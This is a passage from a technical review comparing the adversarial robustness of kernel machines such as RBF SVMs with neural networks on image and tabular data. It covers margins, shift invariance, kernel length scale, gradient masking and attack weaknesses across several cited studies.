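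Their first theorem concerns d classes with one training point each, where every point consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point withstands perturbations of up to about √(2d)/2, or 0.71√d. Gao and colleagues compare it with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class at each training point. With high probability, a perturbation whose size does not grow with d is enough to make this network misclassify.

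The network is easier to fool than the nearest-point classifier because its weight vector for a class must be at right angles to the training points of all d − 1 other classes, which leaves only one direction in a d-dimensional space. A training point has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction is a single Gaussian number with a typical size of 1. An attacker can cancel this component and make a similarly small change to raise another class's score. With 10,000 dimensions, the nearest-point classifier withstands a perturbation of about 71, while a few units are enough to fool the network.

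This theorem doesn't show that linear networks have to be fragile. With one training point per class, the nearest-point classifier is linear, because the nearest point xᵢ is the one with the largest value of xᵢ · x − ½‖xᵢ‖². A linear network with biases could compute these scores exactly. The fragility comes from requiring outputs of exactly 1 and 0, which constrains how the network fits the data rather than what its architecture can compute.

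A further theorem covers 2ᵈ training points in two classes. Each point is Az, where A is a random d-by-d Gaussian matrix and z is a list of d entries, each −1 or +1. The last entry of z is the label. As before, the classes are separated by a distance proportional to √d, but a linear network that outputs the labels exactly fails at a distance that does not grow with d. Here the nearest-point classifier is nonlinear, so the comparison does involve a limit on what linear networks can compute.

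Gao and colleagues tested this second setting by training linear networks with cross-entropy and 12 input dimensions, without forcing the outputs to be exact. Of 50 networks, 20 fitted the training data perfectly, and 18 of those had weights close to the predicted direction. On average, these 18 withstood perturbations 36% as large as the nearest-point classifier could, close to the predicted 33%. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the corresponding ratio, estimated from their gradients, was also about 33%. When they varied the dimension, they covered only 7 to 17, a narrow range for testing a claim about growth with √d.

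For nonlinear networks, they compare two routes from an input to a point in another class. Let θ be the angle between the direct route and the gradient of the score difference. Moving along the direct route changes the scores at only cos θ times the rate that an attacker achieves by following the gradient. If the gradient has about the same size everywhere, then

attack distance ≈ |cos θ| × distance needed along the direct route

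This resembles Tanay and Griffin's formula for a tilted boundary, except that Gao and colleagues measure the angle against the nearest point of another class instead of the class average.

The evidence from real images is weaker. For MNIST, they blanked out part of a 7 until the network saw a 1, and took half the distance between the two images as the change a person would need to see a different digit. Across five images, attacks needed 25% to 82% of that change. On four ImageNet photographs of English springers, attacks succeeded at 6% to 8% of half the distance to the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The cosines were typically only a few thousandths, so the simple formula fails there. A version that allows the gradient's size to change along the route predicted 3% to 8%. Half the distance between two photographs is also a poor estimate of the smallest meaningful change, since two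 pictures of the same dog can be just as far apart.

Compression in this sense isn't specific to networks. Any smooth two-class score responds to small changes in only one direction, its gradient, and the theorem for nonlinear networks assumes little more than that. It therefore applies to an RBF SVM as well. What can differ is where the gradient points. For the SVM, it is

∇f(x) = 2g Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) (xᵢ − x)

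With a short length scale, only the closest support vectors contribute to the gradient. Halfway between two isolated points of opposite classes, the gradient points straight from one to the other, so cos θ is 1 and there is no compression. With a long length scale, thousands of support vectors contribute, and the sum of their contributions may point in a quite different direction.

The compression account predicts that an SVM will be more robust than a network where the SVM's gradient is better aligned with the direction to the nearest opposing example. Gao and colleagues did not test kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines usually need larger perturbations, which fits the prediction. But they did not measure this alignment, and a smaller gradient relative to the score could also explain the result.

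### Shift invariance and the margin

If a convolutional network averages its filters' outputs over the whole image, and the image wraps around at the edges, shifting the image does not change the prediction. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this useful property can make the margin much smaller.

Their example has one training image per class, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot, both on a grey background. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. If the dots are in the same place, the images are a distance of 2 apart, and the best boundary is 1 from each. A linear classifier that must give every shifted copy the same label can use only the average brightness. In an image with d pixels, an attacker can cancel the white dot's effect on the average by darkening every pixel by 1/d, a perturbation of Euclidean length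 1/√d. For a 28-by-28 image, each pixel changes by 0.0013 and the total length is 0.036, so the image looks the same.

Trained networks matched these figures. Fooling a fully connected network took a perturbation of length about 1, while one of about 1/√d fooled a shift-invariant convolutional network. Singla and colleagues proved the result for infinitely wide networks, which behave like machines with fixed kernels. Both models in the proof are therefore kernel machines trained in the same way, and one is fragile because its kernel ignores position, even though its features are fixed and its training is convex.

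An RBF kernel takes position into account. Trained on just the two dot images, an RBF SVM puts the boundary exactly halfway between them for any length scale, so an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. Training it on all 784 shifted copies of each image would make its classifications independent of position. By symmetry, every training point then gets the same weight, which makes the margin easy to calculate. With σ = 1, the margin is about 0.04, almost as small as the linear classifier's. With σ = 0.3, it is about 0.60, close to the 0.71 of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Shift invariance therefore reduces the margin much more for a classifier that is nearly linear over the relevant distances than for a local one.

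The cleanest experiment on real data used MNIST and a network with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding around the image, this is an ordinary fully connected network. More padding lets the filters slide further and makes the network more shift-invariant. The share of shifted images that kept their predicted label rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with the most padding, and the more invariant networks were less robust. Because the number and size of the filters stayed the same, this experiment comes much closer to isolating a cause than a comparison of unrelated architectures does.

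Singla and colleagues found the same pattern in broader comparisons. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, fully connected networks had similar clean accuracy to shift-invariant ones but were more robust. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a fully connected network gave shifted images the same label only about a third of the time, compared with over 75% for several ResNets. These two networks also lost accuracy more slowly than the ResNets as the attack grew stronger. This is weaker evidence, because they had lower clean accuracy and differed from the ResNets in many other ways. The attacks on the smaller data sets used only ten gradient steps, which may overstate robustness.

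Shift invariance can also help. Singla and colleagues built two artificial data sets with 2,000 input dimensions and measured the average Euclidean distance that an attack needed:

| Data | Vectors per class | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perpendicular vectors | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random perpendicular vectors | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
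| Sine and cosine waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Shifted copies of a random vector point in many new directions, so the classes spread through the whole space. A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so the classes stay within the same few dimensions. The convolutional network was more robust on the wave data. In a third data set, Singla and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and the linear margin separately, using fully connected networks. Adding dimensions made little difference when the margin was large, which suggests that invariance reduces robustness mainly by shrinking the margin.

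If this account is right, a kernel SVM should be more robust than a convolutional network on data where shifts bring the classes closer together, but no more robust than a fully connected network, which isn't shift-invariant either. Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines were usually more robust than fully connected networks too, which contradicts the idea that shift invariance explains the whole gap. Training RBF SVMs with and without shifted copies of real images would test the mechanism itself, but neither Yadav and colleagues nor Singla and colleagues did this.

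## Direct comparisons of kernel machines and neural networks

In two studies, researchers trained kernel machines and neural networks on the same images and attacked both. Richardson and Weiss generated images for which they knew that an accurate and robust classifier exists, while Yadav and colleagues tested many kinds of kernel machine on standard data. Both studies found that kernel machines are usually more robust. But in Yadav and colleagues' results, robustness differs widely between kernel machines, sometimes by more than the gap between a kernel machine and a network.

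### Images with a known best classifier

When a network trained on photographs is fragile, the cause may be the data, since nobody knows whether any classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. Richardson and Weiss avoided this problem by generating images from known probability distributions. They took a labelled collection, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, fitted a separate statistical model to each class, and generated new training and test images from the two models. Because they knew the probability density of each class, they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the class with the higher density at a given image x. If the two classes are equally common, no classifier can be more accurate on these data.

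Their statistical model is a mixture of factor analysers. Each component of the mixture generates an image as

x = μ + Az + η

where μ is an average image, z is a short list of random numbers, the matrix A turns those numbers into changes to the image, and η is faint noise in every pixel. A component therefore covers a flat patch with only a few dimensions, and many patches together approximate the curved surface on which the images lie. The list z had ten entries for faces and six for digits.

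This gave them 12 two-class problems with faces, based on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, and three with pairs of MNIST digits. The faces are somewhat blurred but close to real ones. When tested on real photographs, convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on these faces were only about 5 percentage points less accurate than CNNs trained on real photographs.

### When the best classifier is robust

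Richardson and Weiss proved that the optimal classifier is robust if the two classes are symmetric. Symmetric here means that the noise has the same small standard deviation σ in every component of both classes, and that every matrix A has the same singular values, so all the patches are equally spread out. As σ approaches zero, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearest patch.

Let d be the smallest distance between a patch of one class and a patch of the other. Almost every image lies very close to a patch of its own class, so it is at least about d from every patch of the other class. Perturbing the image changes its distance to any patch by at most the length of the perturbation. If the perturbation is shorter than d/2, the image is still closer to its own class and its label does not change. This argument holds for any number of pixels.

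Unequal noise can remove this protection. Suppose both classes are centred on zero along some direction, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 1. The two densities are equal about 0.03 from zero, so the optimal classifier assigns points closer than that to the first class and all others to the second. This classifier is right about 99% of the time, but an attacker can change the label of nearly any point in the first class by moving it a few hundredths. When Richardson and Weiss added one very noisy component to each class of their male and female faces, the average perturbation that fooled the optimal classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9.

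For the symmetric data sets, they set σ to 0.01 in every component but left the matrices A unchanged, so the data meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, though the results were still close to the theory. In the symmetric male and female data, the average distance from an image to the nearest patch of the other class was 6.2, and fooling the optimal classifier took a perturbation of 3.3, about half that distance.

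### The networks and SVMs on the symmetric data

Richardson and Weiss then trained a CNN, a linear SVM and an RBF SVM on each symmetric data set. With no perturbation budget, they measured how far the attack had to move each image before its label changed, and averaged the Euclidean distance over successful attacks on correctly classified images. They attacked the CNN with the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For the SVMs and the optimal classifier, they took small steps along the gradient until the image crossed the boundary. They repeated some of these gradient attacks with the Carlini-Wagner method and got similar distances.

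| Task | Optimal classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On the face data, a perturbation with an average length below 1.5 is almost invisible, while one of about 3 visibly changes the face. In all 15 problems, the CNN was at least 98% accurate on clean images but easier to fool than the optimal classifier. The gap was much larger for faces than for digits. On the Smiling task, the perturbation needed to fool the CNN was 27% as long as the one needed to fool the optimal classifier, compared with 70% on 4s and 5s.

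Richardson and Weiss trained CNNs on up to a million generated images and found that the extra data did not significantly improve robustness. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help either. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Only one value of that setting produced a robust CNN, and that CNN was clearly less accurate than the RBF SVM.

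A lack of nonlinearity cannot explain every one of these failures. In a simpler test, each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face, with 49,152 numbers per image. The best boundary for these data is a plane halfway between the two faces. Fooling this optimal classifier takes large, visible changes, but the CNN learned a boundary that tiny perturbations could cross.

### Two margin-maximising classifiers, one of them fragile

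Both SVMs in these experiments maximise a margin, but on the Smiling task the RBF SVM withstood perturbations almost four times as large as the linear SVM did. Maximising a margin is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. Richardson and Weiss explain that the optimal boundary is curved, so a linear SVM cannot approximate it well. The linear SVM classifies every test image correctly, but only with a plane that passes very close to many of them.

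The choice of C may account for some of the difference, since Tanay and Griffin's linear SVMs became much less robust as C grew, and Richardson and Weiss do not report tuning it for theirs. They did tune the RBF SVM's length scale, choosing the shortest one that still gave high accuracy. When the length scale was too long, the RBF SVM behaved much like the linear one. Comparing length scales gives better evidence about nonlinearity than the comparison with the CNN, because the loss, the data and the type of model stay the same. On these data, an SVM needs a sufficiently local kernel to be robust.

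Richardson and Weiss's experiment rules out the explanation that the data made every accurate classifier fragile. But the CNN and the RBF SVM differ in many ways, and the experiment does not show which difference is responsible, so we can't conclude that the CNN was fragile because it was too linear. Richardson and Weiss thought the RBF SVM was probably no less linear than the CNN, although they did not measure this. They blamed suboptimal training and suggested that CNNs need better regularisation.

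They also contrasted their results with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute fragility to predictive features that are easy to disturb. However, the linear SVM shows that the symmetric data contain such features too. Its score on the Smiling task predicts the class of every test image, but an average perturbation of 0.58 is enough to reverse the prediction. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, this score is a useful feature that is non-robust for any Euclidean budget above about 0.58. The CNN may have learned a similar feature.

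The RBF SVM's distances are less certain than the others. On the five tasks where it classified every clean image correctly, between 4% and 22% of the images kept their correct label after the attack. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could always replace an image with one from the other class, so the attack failed to find a perturbation that existed. The same attack never failed on the linear SVM. The average distances exclude the images where the attack failed. On other images, it may also have found larger perturbations than necessary, which would make the RBF SVM look more robust than it is.

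### Results on real images

The ranking was the same on five tasks with real CelebA photographs. Small perturbations fooled the CNN and the linear SVM, while fooling the RBF SVM required visible changes. The RBF SVM's clean accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the CNN's on two of the tasks, bangs and heavy make-up, so lower accuracy is unlikely to explain its robustness there. It was 5 points less accurate at telling men from women.

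Richardson and Weiss also trained the three models on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and deer. The RBF SVM again withstood the largest perturbations, but its clean accuracy was on average 7% lower than the CNN's, so part of its advantage may reflect a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since the linear SVM was 25% less accurate than the RBF SVM and was the easiest to fool.

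### A wider range of models

Yadav and colleagues tested SVMs, kernel logistic regression (which uses cross-entropy) and kernel ridge regression (which uses squared error), each with both a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel. They compared these kernel machines with fully connected networks, LeNet-5 (a small CNN) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger CNN).

Most of the experiments used three sets of 28-by-28 images in ten classes: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST). Smaller experiments used CIFAR-10, Street View House Numbers (SVHN) and three tabular data sets.

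For SVMs and ridge regression, Yadav and colleagues tried eight length scales from 0.05 to 6 and several regularisation strengths. For kernel logistic regression, they tried four length scales from 0.5 to 4 and five learning rates. They searched 108 combinations of settings for the fully connected networks, but trained LeNet and WideResNet with standard settings. In each search, they kept the model with the best clean accuracy.

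They attacked each model with projected gradient descent and with AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, and reported whichever accuracy was lower. The percentages below are accuracies on clean images and under max-norm attacks:

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
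| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

The Fashion-MNIST results are strong evidence of a real difference. The Laplacian SVM and LeNet had almost the same clean accuracy, but at 8/255 the SVM's accuracy was 42 percentage points higher, a gap too large to be explained by differences in clean accuracy.

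On KMNIST, the ranking depends on the budget. At 8/255, both CNNs were more accurate than any kernel machine in the table, but at 20/255 the three Laplacian machines were more accurate than both CNNs. The Gaussian SVM was less accurate than LeNet at every budget up to 40/255, although Yadav and colleagues describe SVMs in general as more robust than LeNet. On QMNIST, LeNet and Laplacian ridge regression scored 96.4% and 96.5% at 8/255, but 79.7% and 89.6% at 20/255.

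Networks also differed greatly from each other. At 20/255 on KMNIST, LeNet was 27 points ahead of WideResNet, even though WideResNet had been the best model at 8/255. Neural networks therefore have no single level of robustness, and the size of the gap between them and kernel machines depends on which network is compared.

Yadav and colleagues also split each data set into 45 two-class problems, one for every pair of classes. Kernel machines were more robust than fully connected networks on most of them, and the advantage grew with the budget. The most extreme example they give is T-shirts versus bags in Fashion-MNIST, where Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected network at a budget of 20/255.

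The image-by-image comparison used an estimate of the smallest max-norm perturbation that fools each model, found by repeatedly narrowing the range between a size limit at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds. For Fashion-MNIST, it used 388 test images that every model had classified correctly, which removes the direct effect of differences in clean accuracy but favours easy images. For the median image, kernel logistic regression withstood a larger perturbation than adversarially trained networks did. On KMNIST, it withstood nearly twice as much.

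### Large differences between models with the same kind of kernel

The most striking result is on KMNIST at a budget of 40/255, where Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. The other Gaussian kernel machines did much worse, with 16.2% for the SVM and 12.5% for ridge regression.

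Yadav and colleagues trained LeNet against perturbations of up to 16/255, but the test allowed perturbations of up to 40/255. A LeNet trained at 40/255 might have done much better, so the result doesn't show that kernel logistic regression is generally more robust than an adversarially trained network.

The Gaussian SVM's score is also uncertain, because Yadav and colleagues give 16.2% in their main discussion but 3.9% in a more detailed table. The lower figure would put the SVM about level with an ordinary LeNet, which kept 4.1%. With either figure, at least 57 points separate the SVM from Gaussian logistic regression.

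A Gaussian kernel is therefore not enough to make a model robust at this budget. All three Gaussian machines are nonlinear in the simplest sense, so nonlinearity alone cannot explain why one is so much more robust than the others. The most robust one used cross-entropy, the loss that Nar and colleagues blamed for small margins in networks.

However, these results don't show that cross-entropy made the difference. Yadav and colleagues tuned each model's length scale separately, so the three models may have used Gaussian kernels of very different widths. One model could have been much more local than another, or much less curved near the data. The SVM also combined 45 two-class machines, while the other two methods gave each class its own score directly. A cleaner test would fix the length scale and change only the loss, but they do not report one.

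Regularisation may also matter. The hyperparameter search for the SVM and ridge regression included a penalty on the size of the function, whereas the search for logistic regression included a learning rate but no penalty. The result for logistic regression could therefore depend on when training stopped. After one gradient step from zero, kernel logistic regression scores a class by how similar the input is to all the training images in that class, compared with the images in other classes. If training stopped early, the model would stay close to this smooth similarity score. It might miss fine distinctions but also avoid the fragile patterns that an attacker can exploit. Yadav and colleagues did not test this possibility.

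It would fit the lower clean accuracy of kernel logistic regression. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian version classified 87.0% of clean images correctly, 3.6 percentage points below LeNet. With perturbations of 8/255, its accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 26.9% for LeNet. The loss in clean accuracy is small compared with the gain in robustness, but both could have the same cause.

### Smoothness, length scale and penalty

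Experiments within one family of kernel machines come closer to isolating a cause. Yadav and colleagues ran several such experiments on kernel ridge regression, changing one setting while keeping others fixed.

They varied smoothness with the Matérn family of kernels, which has a parameter ν. The Laplacian kernel corresponds to ν = 0.5, and the kernels approach the Gaussian as ν grows. Smoother kernels were less robust on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, while Fashion-MNIST showed no clear pattern. The length scale σ and the penalty stayed the same, but changing ν also changes how quickly similarity fades:

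| Distance between two images | Laplacian similarity | Gaussian similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.905 | 0.995 |
| σ | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3σ | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| 5σ | 0.007 | 0.000004 |

The Laplacian kernel falls faster than the Gaussian close to a training image but has a much longer tail, so the experiment changes the influence of distant training images as well as the smoothness of the function. The effect also seems to depend on the loss. With cross-entropy, Yadav and colleagues found the Gaussian kernel more robust overall than the Laplacian, the opposite of their result with squared error.

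Shorter length scales generally gave higher robust accuracy under strong attacks with a Laplacian kernel, often with lower clean accuracy. The effect was less regular with a Gaussian kernel and varied between data sets, which limits any general claim that making a kernel more local makes it more robust.

The penalty on the norm mattered less than SVM theory might suggest. In Laplacian ridge regression, small and moderate penalties had little effect. Very strong penalties helped against large perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. They brought no consistent benefit on SVHN. This is unsurprising because limiting the norm does not limit how steep a Laplacian kernel machine's score can be.

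Yadav and colleagues also devised a form of adversarial training for kernel logistic regression. An exact version would have to find the worst perturbation of every training image, so they used a linear approximation. For two classes and a max-norm budget of ε, they minimised

Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

The middle term penalises steep scores at the training images, and λ sets the strength of the usual norm penalty. Adding the middle term made Gaussian logistic regression more robust, which supports the idea that steepness near the data is an important part of the problem. In the ten-class comparison, Yadav and colleagues chose the length scale partly for its robustness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new term. Training the ten-class version took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

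### Feature learning in kernel machines

Unlike an ordinary kernel machine, a Recursive Feature Machine learns its measure of distance from the data. It starts as kernel ridge regression, then computes the gradient of the fitted scores at every training image and averages

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For several classes, the formula sums the contributions of the class scores. The next round replaces the squared distance ‖x − z‖² with (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and fits the machine again. The new distance gives more weight to directions in which the score changed quickly and less to those in which it barely changed.

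This can improve accuracy by removing irrelevant variation. It also makes the kernel more sensitive to small movements in the directions that the model already relied on. On SVHN, Yadav and colleagues compared a Gaussian kernel machine with the feature-learning version that uses the same length scale:

| Max-norm budget | Fixed Gaussian kernel | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
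| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |

Feature learning added 20 points of clean accuracy, but this advantage had disappeared by a perturbation size of 4/255. On KMNIST and QMNIST, the fixed kernels were also more robust, and further rounds of feature learning made Laplacian machines less robust. Still, the feature-learning machines were more robust than fully connected networks on almost all pairs of classes in the three main data sets. The lack of feature learning may explain some of the robustness gap between kernel machines and networks, but these results suggest it does not explain all of it.

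The same method had the opposite effect on Phishing, a tabular dataset of features of legitimate and fraudulent websites. Under the smallest attack, feature learning raised accuracy from 31.1% to 63.5%, while the fully connected network scored 42.0%. Learned features don't always reduce robustness, and the effect depends on which features help prediction in a given dataset.

### Random features and gradient masking

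A kernel machine becomes slow when the training set is large, because it compares every new input with the training points. A random feature classifier avoids this by training a linear classifier on thousands of fixed random features. With enough features, the inner product of two feature vectors approximates the kernel.

A random feature approximation can match a kernel's accuracy without matching its robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a Gaussian classifier with 50,000 random features and cross-entropy loss reached 89.7% clean accuracy, higher than the 87.0% of Gaussian kernel logistic regression. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was only 42.9%, compared with 72.3% for kernel logistic regression. Yadav and colleagues tuned the two models separately, so the approximation may not be the only cause of this gap. But they also found that Gaussian random feature classifiers became steadily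 more robust with more features, which suggests that too few features leave weaknesses that the exact kernel does not have.

On KMNIST at 20/255, a classifier with 50,000 Laplacian random features seemed to keep 81.1% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Accuracy fell to 8.6% when Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random perturbations. This drop is a clear sign of gradient masking. They attribute it to the features' occasional very high frequencies, which make the score oscillate rapidly.

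SPSA was weaker than the gradient attacks against the exact kernel machines and the networks, so Yadav and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was absent. The check is weaker evidence than this suggests, because they estimated each gradient from only 16 random patterns, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. In a space of 784 pixels, an estimate from 16 patterns has a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. At 40/255 on KMNIST, SPSA left the Gaussian SVM with 58.9% accuracy, while the gradient attack reduced it to 3.9%. An attack this weak will expose severe masking, as it did for the Laplacian random features, but it can easily miss milder masking.

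The published SPSA figures for Gaussian kernel logistic regression cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the data set behind the 73.4% result. On QMNIST, the gradient attack was 17 points stronger than SPSA at the largest budget listed. This makes severe gradient masking less likely for this kind of model, but testing the KMNIST model with a stronger independent attack would be more convincing, especially since earlier studies found some kernel SVMs fragile.

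### Weaker results on other data

The advantage of kernel machines was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of classes, such as dogs and ships. On four of them, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most about 4 percentage points. LeNet performed about as well as the kernel machines under Euclidean attacks and better under max-norm attacks.

This seems to conflict with Richardson and Weiss, who found an RBF SVM clearly harder to fool than a CNN on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks, class pairs, robustness measures and rules for choosing the length scale. Richardson and Weiss took the shortest length scale that still gave high accuracy, while Yadav and colleagues took the one that gave the best clean accuracy. If robustness depends strongly on the length scale, these rules could lead to different conclusions about the same kind of model.

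On SVHN, Laplacian ridge regression and a fully connected network were about equally robust. Results were also mixed on tabular data, where the attack could make only changes that kept an entry plausible, for example by keeping related columns consistent. Ridge regression did better than the network on the Bank Marketing data, but the network did better on Adult, a set of census records. Under the smallest attack budget, the network kept 64.2% accuracy on Adult and ridge regression kept 51.2%. Much of that gap existed before the attack, when their accuracies were 84.3% and 72.4%.

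Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they studied relatively simple data, on which kernel machines can compete with networks in accuracy. Their image attacks covered only max-norm and Euclidean perturbations, and they did not prove that kernel machines are more robust. They note that the main attacks were developed for neural networks and so may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because they expect kernel machines to have smooth loss surfaces, which gradient attacks should handle well. But a smooth surface can be nearly flat, and gradient attacks can stall on kernel machines, as the failed searches against Richardson and Weiss's RBF SVMs show.

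## Kernel width, weak attacks and lost accuracy

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack searched badly. Bad searches are a particular risk with RBF kernels, because a short length scale can flatten the score around the data without moving the decision boundary.

### The same margin with a vanishing slope

Consider a kernel machine with a single input and two support vectors, at 1 and −1, with equal and opposite weights:

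f(x) = exp(−g(x − 1)²) − exp(−g(x + 1)²)

As before, g = 1/(2σ²), so a larger g means a shorter length scale. The score is positive to the right of zero and negative to the left, whatever the value of g. An attacker who starts at x = 1 therefore always has to move a distance of 1. But the slope at that point is 4g · exp(−4g), which collapses as g grows:

| g | Length scale σ | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Distance estimated as score ÷ slope | True distance |
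|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.073 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0027 | 370 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.00000004 | 24 million | 1 |

Suppose each step of the attack moves x by 0.1 times the slope. With g = 0.25, the attack crosses the boundary in 17 steps. With g = 5, the first step is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds the result back to 1 and x never changes.

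Steps of a fixed length would solve this problem, because the slope at x = 1 still has the correct sign. They do not help an attacker who starts at x = 1.1 when g = 5, because the score peaks almost exactly at 1 and falls as x increases beyond that. The attacker, trying to lower the score, moves away from the boundary, and the score approaches zero without changing sign. With g = 0.25, the peak is at about 1.54, so the same attack moves towards the boundary.

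Black-box attacks that estimate the slope from nearby scores have the same weakness. A finite-difference attack compares f(x + h) with f(x − h). At x = 1, with g = 5 and h = 0.01, the two scores differ by less than a billionth, which is too small to show up in single precision, so the estimated slope is zero. Widening h to 0.5 gives a difference of 0.000013, which is enough to reveal the right direction. In an image with hundreds of pixels, however, a random wide probe is unlikely to point towards the other class. The black-box check that Yadav and colleagues used to look for gradient masking also estimates slopes from score differences, so it could miss this kind of flatness.

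Other attacks avoid the problem because they don't rely on the local slope. An attacker who knows one point in the other class can repeatedly halve the interval between that point and x to locate the boundary. The attacker can also compute a path on a model with a wider kernel and apply it to the model with the narrow kernel. In the example, this works perfectly because both models have the same boundary.

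### Attack success as the kernel narrows

Han and Rubinstein found this pattern in real data. They trained RBF SVMs with different length scales on pairs of MNIST digits, on pairs from USPS (a set of digits scanned from envelopes) and on Spambase (a set of emails described by 57 features). They attacked each model with gradient descent and counted a success if the label changed within 30 steps. Some of their results, converted to length scales, are:

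| Attack | Length scale σ | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Support vectors near the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 into 2 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | 2.2 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 68.4% |
| | 2.0 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| | 1.0 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 3 into 4 | 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| | 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| USPS, 1 into 0 | 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
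| | 4.1 | 99.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| | 2.9 | 99.4% | 8.0% | 98.3% |
| Spambase, non-spam into spam | 1.6 | 91.3% | 61.7% | 100% |
| | 0.10 | 92.1% | 31.4% | 53.6% |
| | 0.07 | 91.4% | 9.9% | 41.8% |

Han and Rubinstein call the sudden drop a phase transition. For 1s and 2s, shortening the length scale from 2.2 to 2.0 cut the success rate from 90% to 36%. Clean accuracy barely changed, so tuning the model on clean data would have given little reason to prefer one length scale to the other. Han and Rubinstein also varied the SVM's error penalty C in some of these comparisons, which had much less effect. The drop remained when they limited the total change and the change to each pixel.

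The last column of the table gives their predictor of attack success, which is the share of support vectors whose closest support vector of the other class is at most 2/√g (about 2.8σ) away. At that distance, the kernel's similarity has fallen to 0.018. If most support vectors are farther than this from the other class, an attacker has to cross a gap where neither class has much influence on the score.

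The predictor tracks the MNIST results in the table quite well but fails badly on USPS, where it was 98.3% for an attack that succeeded only 8.0% of the time. Han and Rubinstein describe it as similar to a margin. But in the two-point example, the support vectors are 2 apart, so the predictor drops from 100% to zero as g passes 1, while the margin stays at 1. It predicts whether gradient descent can cross the gap, rather than how wide the gap is.

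### A better attack on the same SVMs

Han and Rubinstein also attacked SVMs trained on all ten digits, which compute one score per class. Their gradient-descent attack lowered the score of the predicted class, f₁. This can fail because the score of the runner-up, f₂, may fall too and never overtake it. They therefore tried to lower the ratio f₁/f₂ instead. If both scores are positive, the new attack moves in the direction of

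−∇f₁ + (f₁/f₂)∇f₂

When f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1, the gradient of f₂ counts nine times as much as the gradient of f₁, so the attacker gives more weight to approaching the other class than to leaving the current one.

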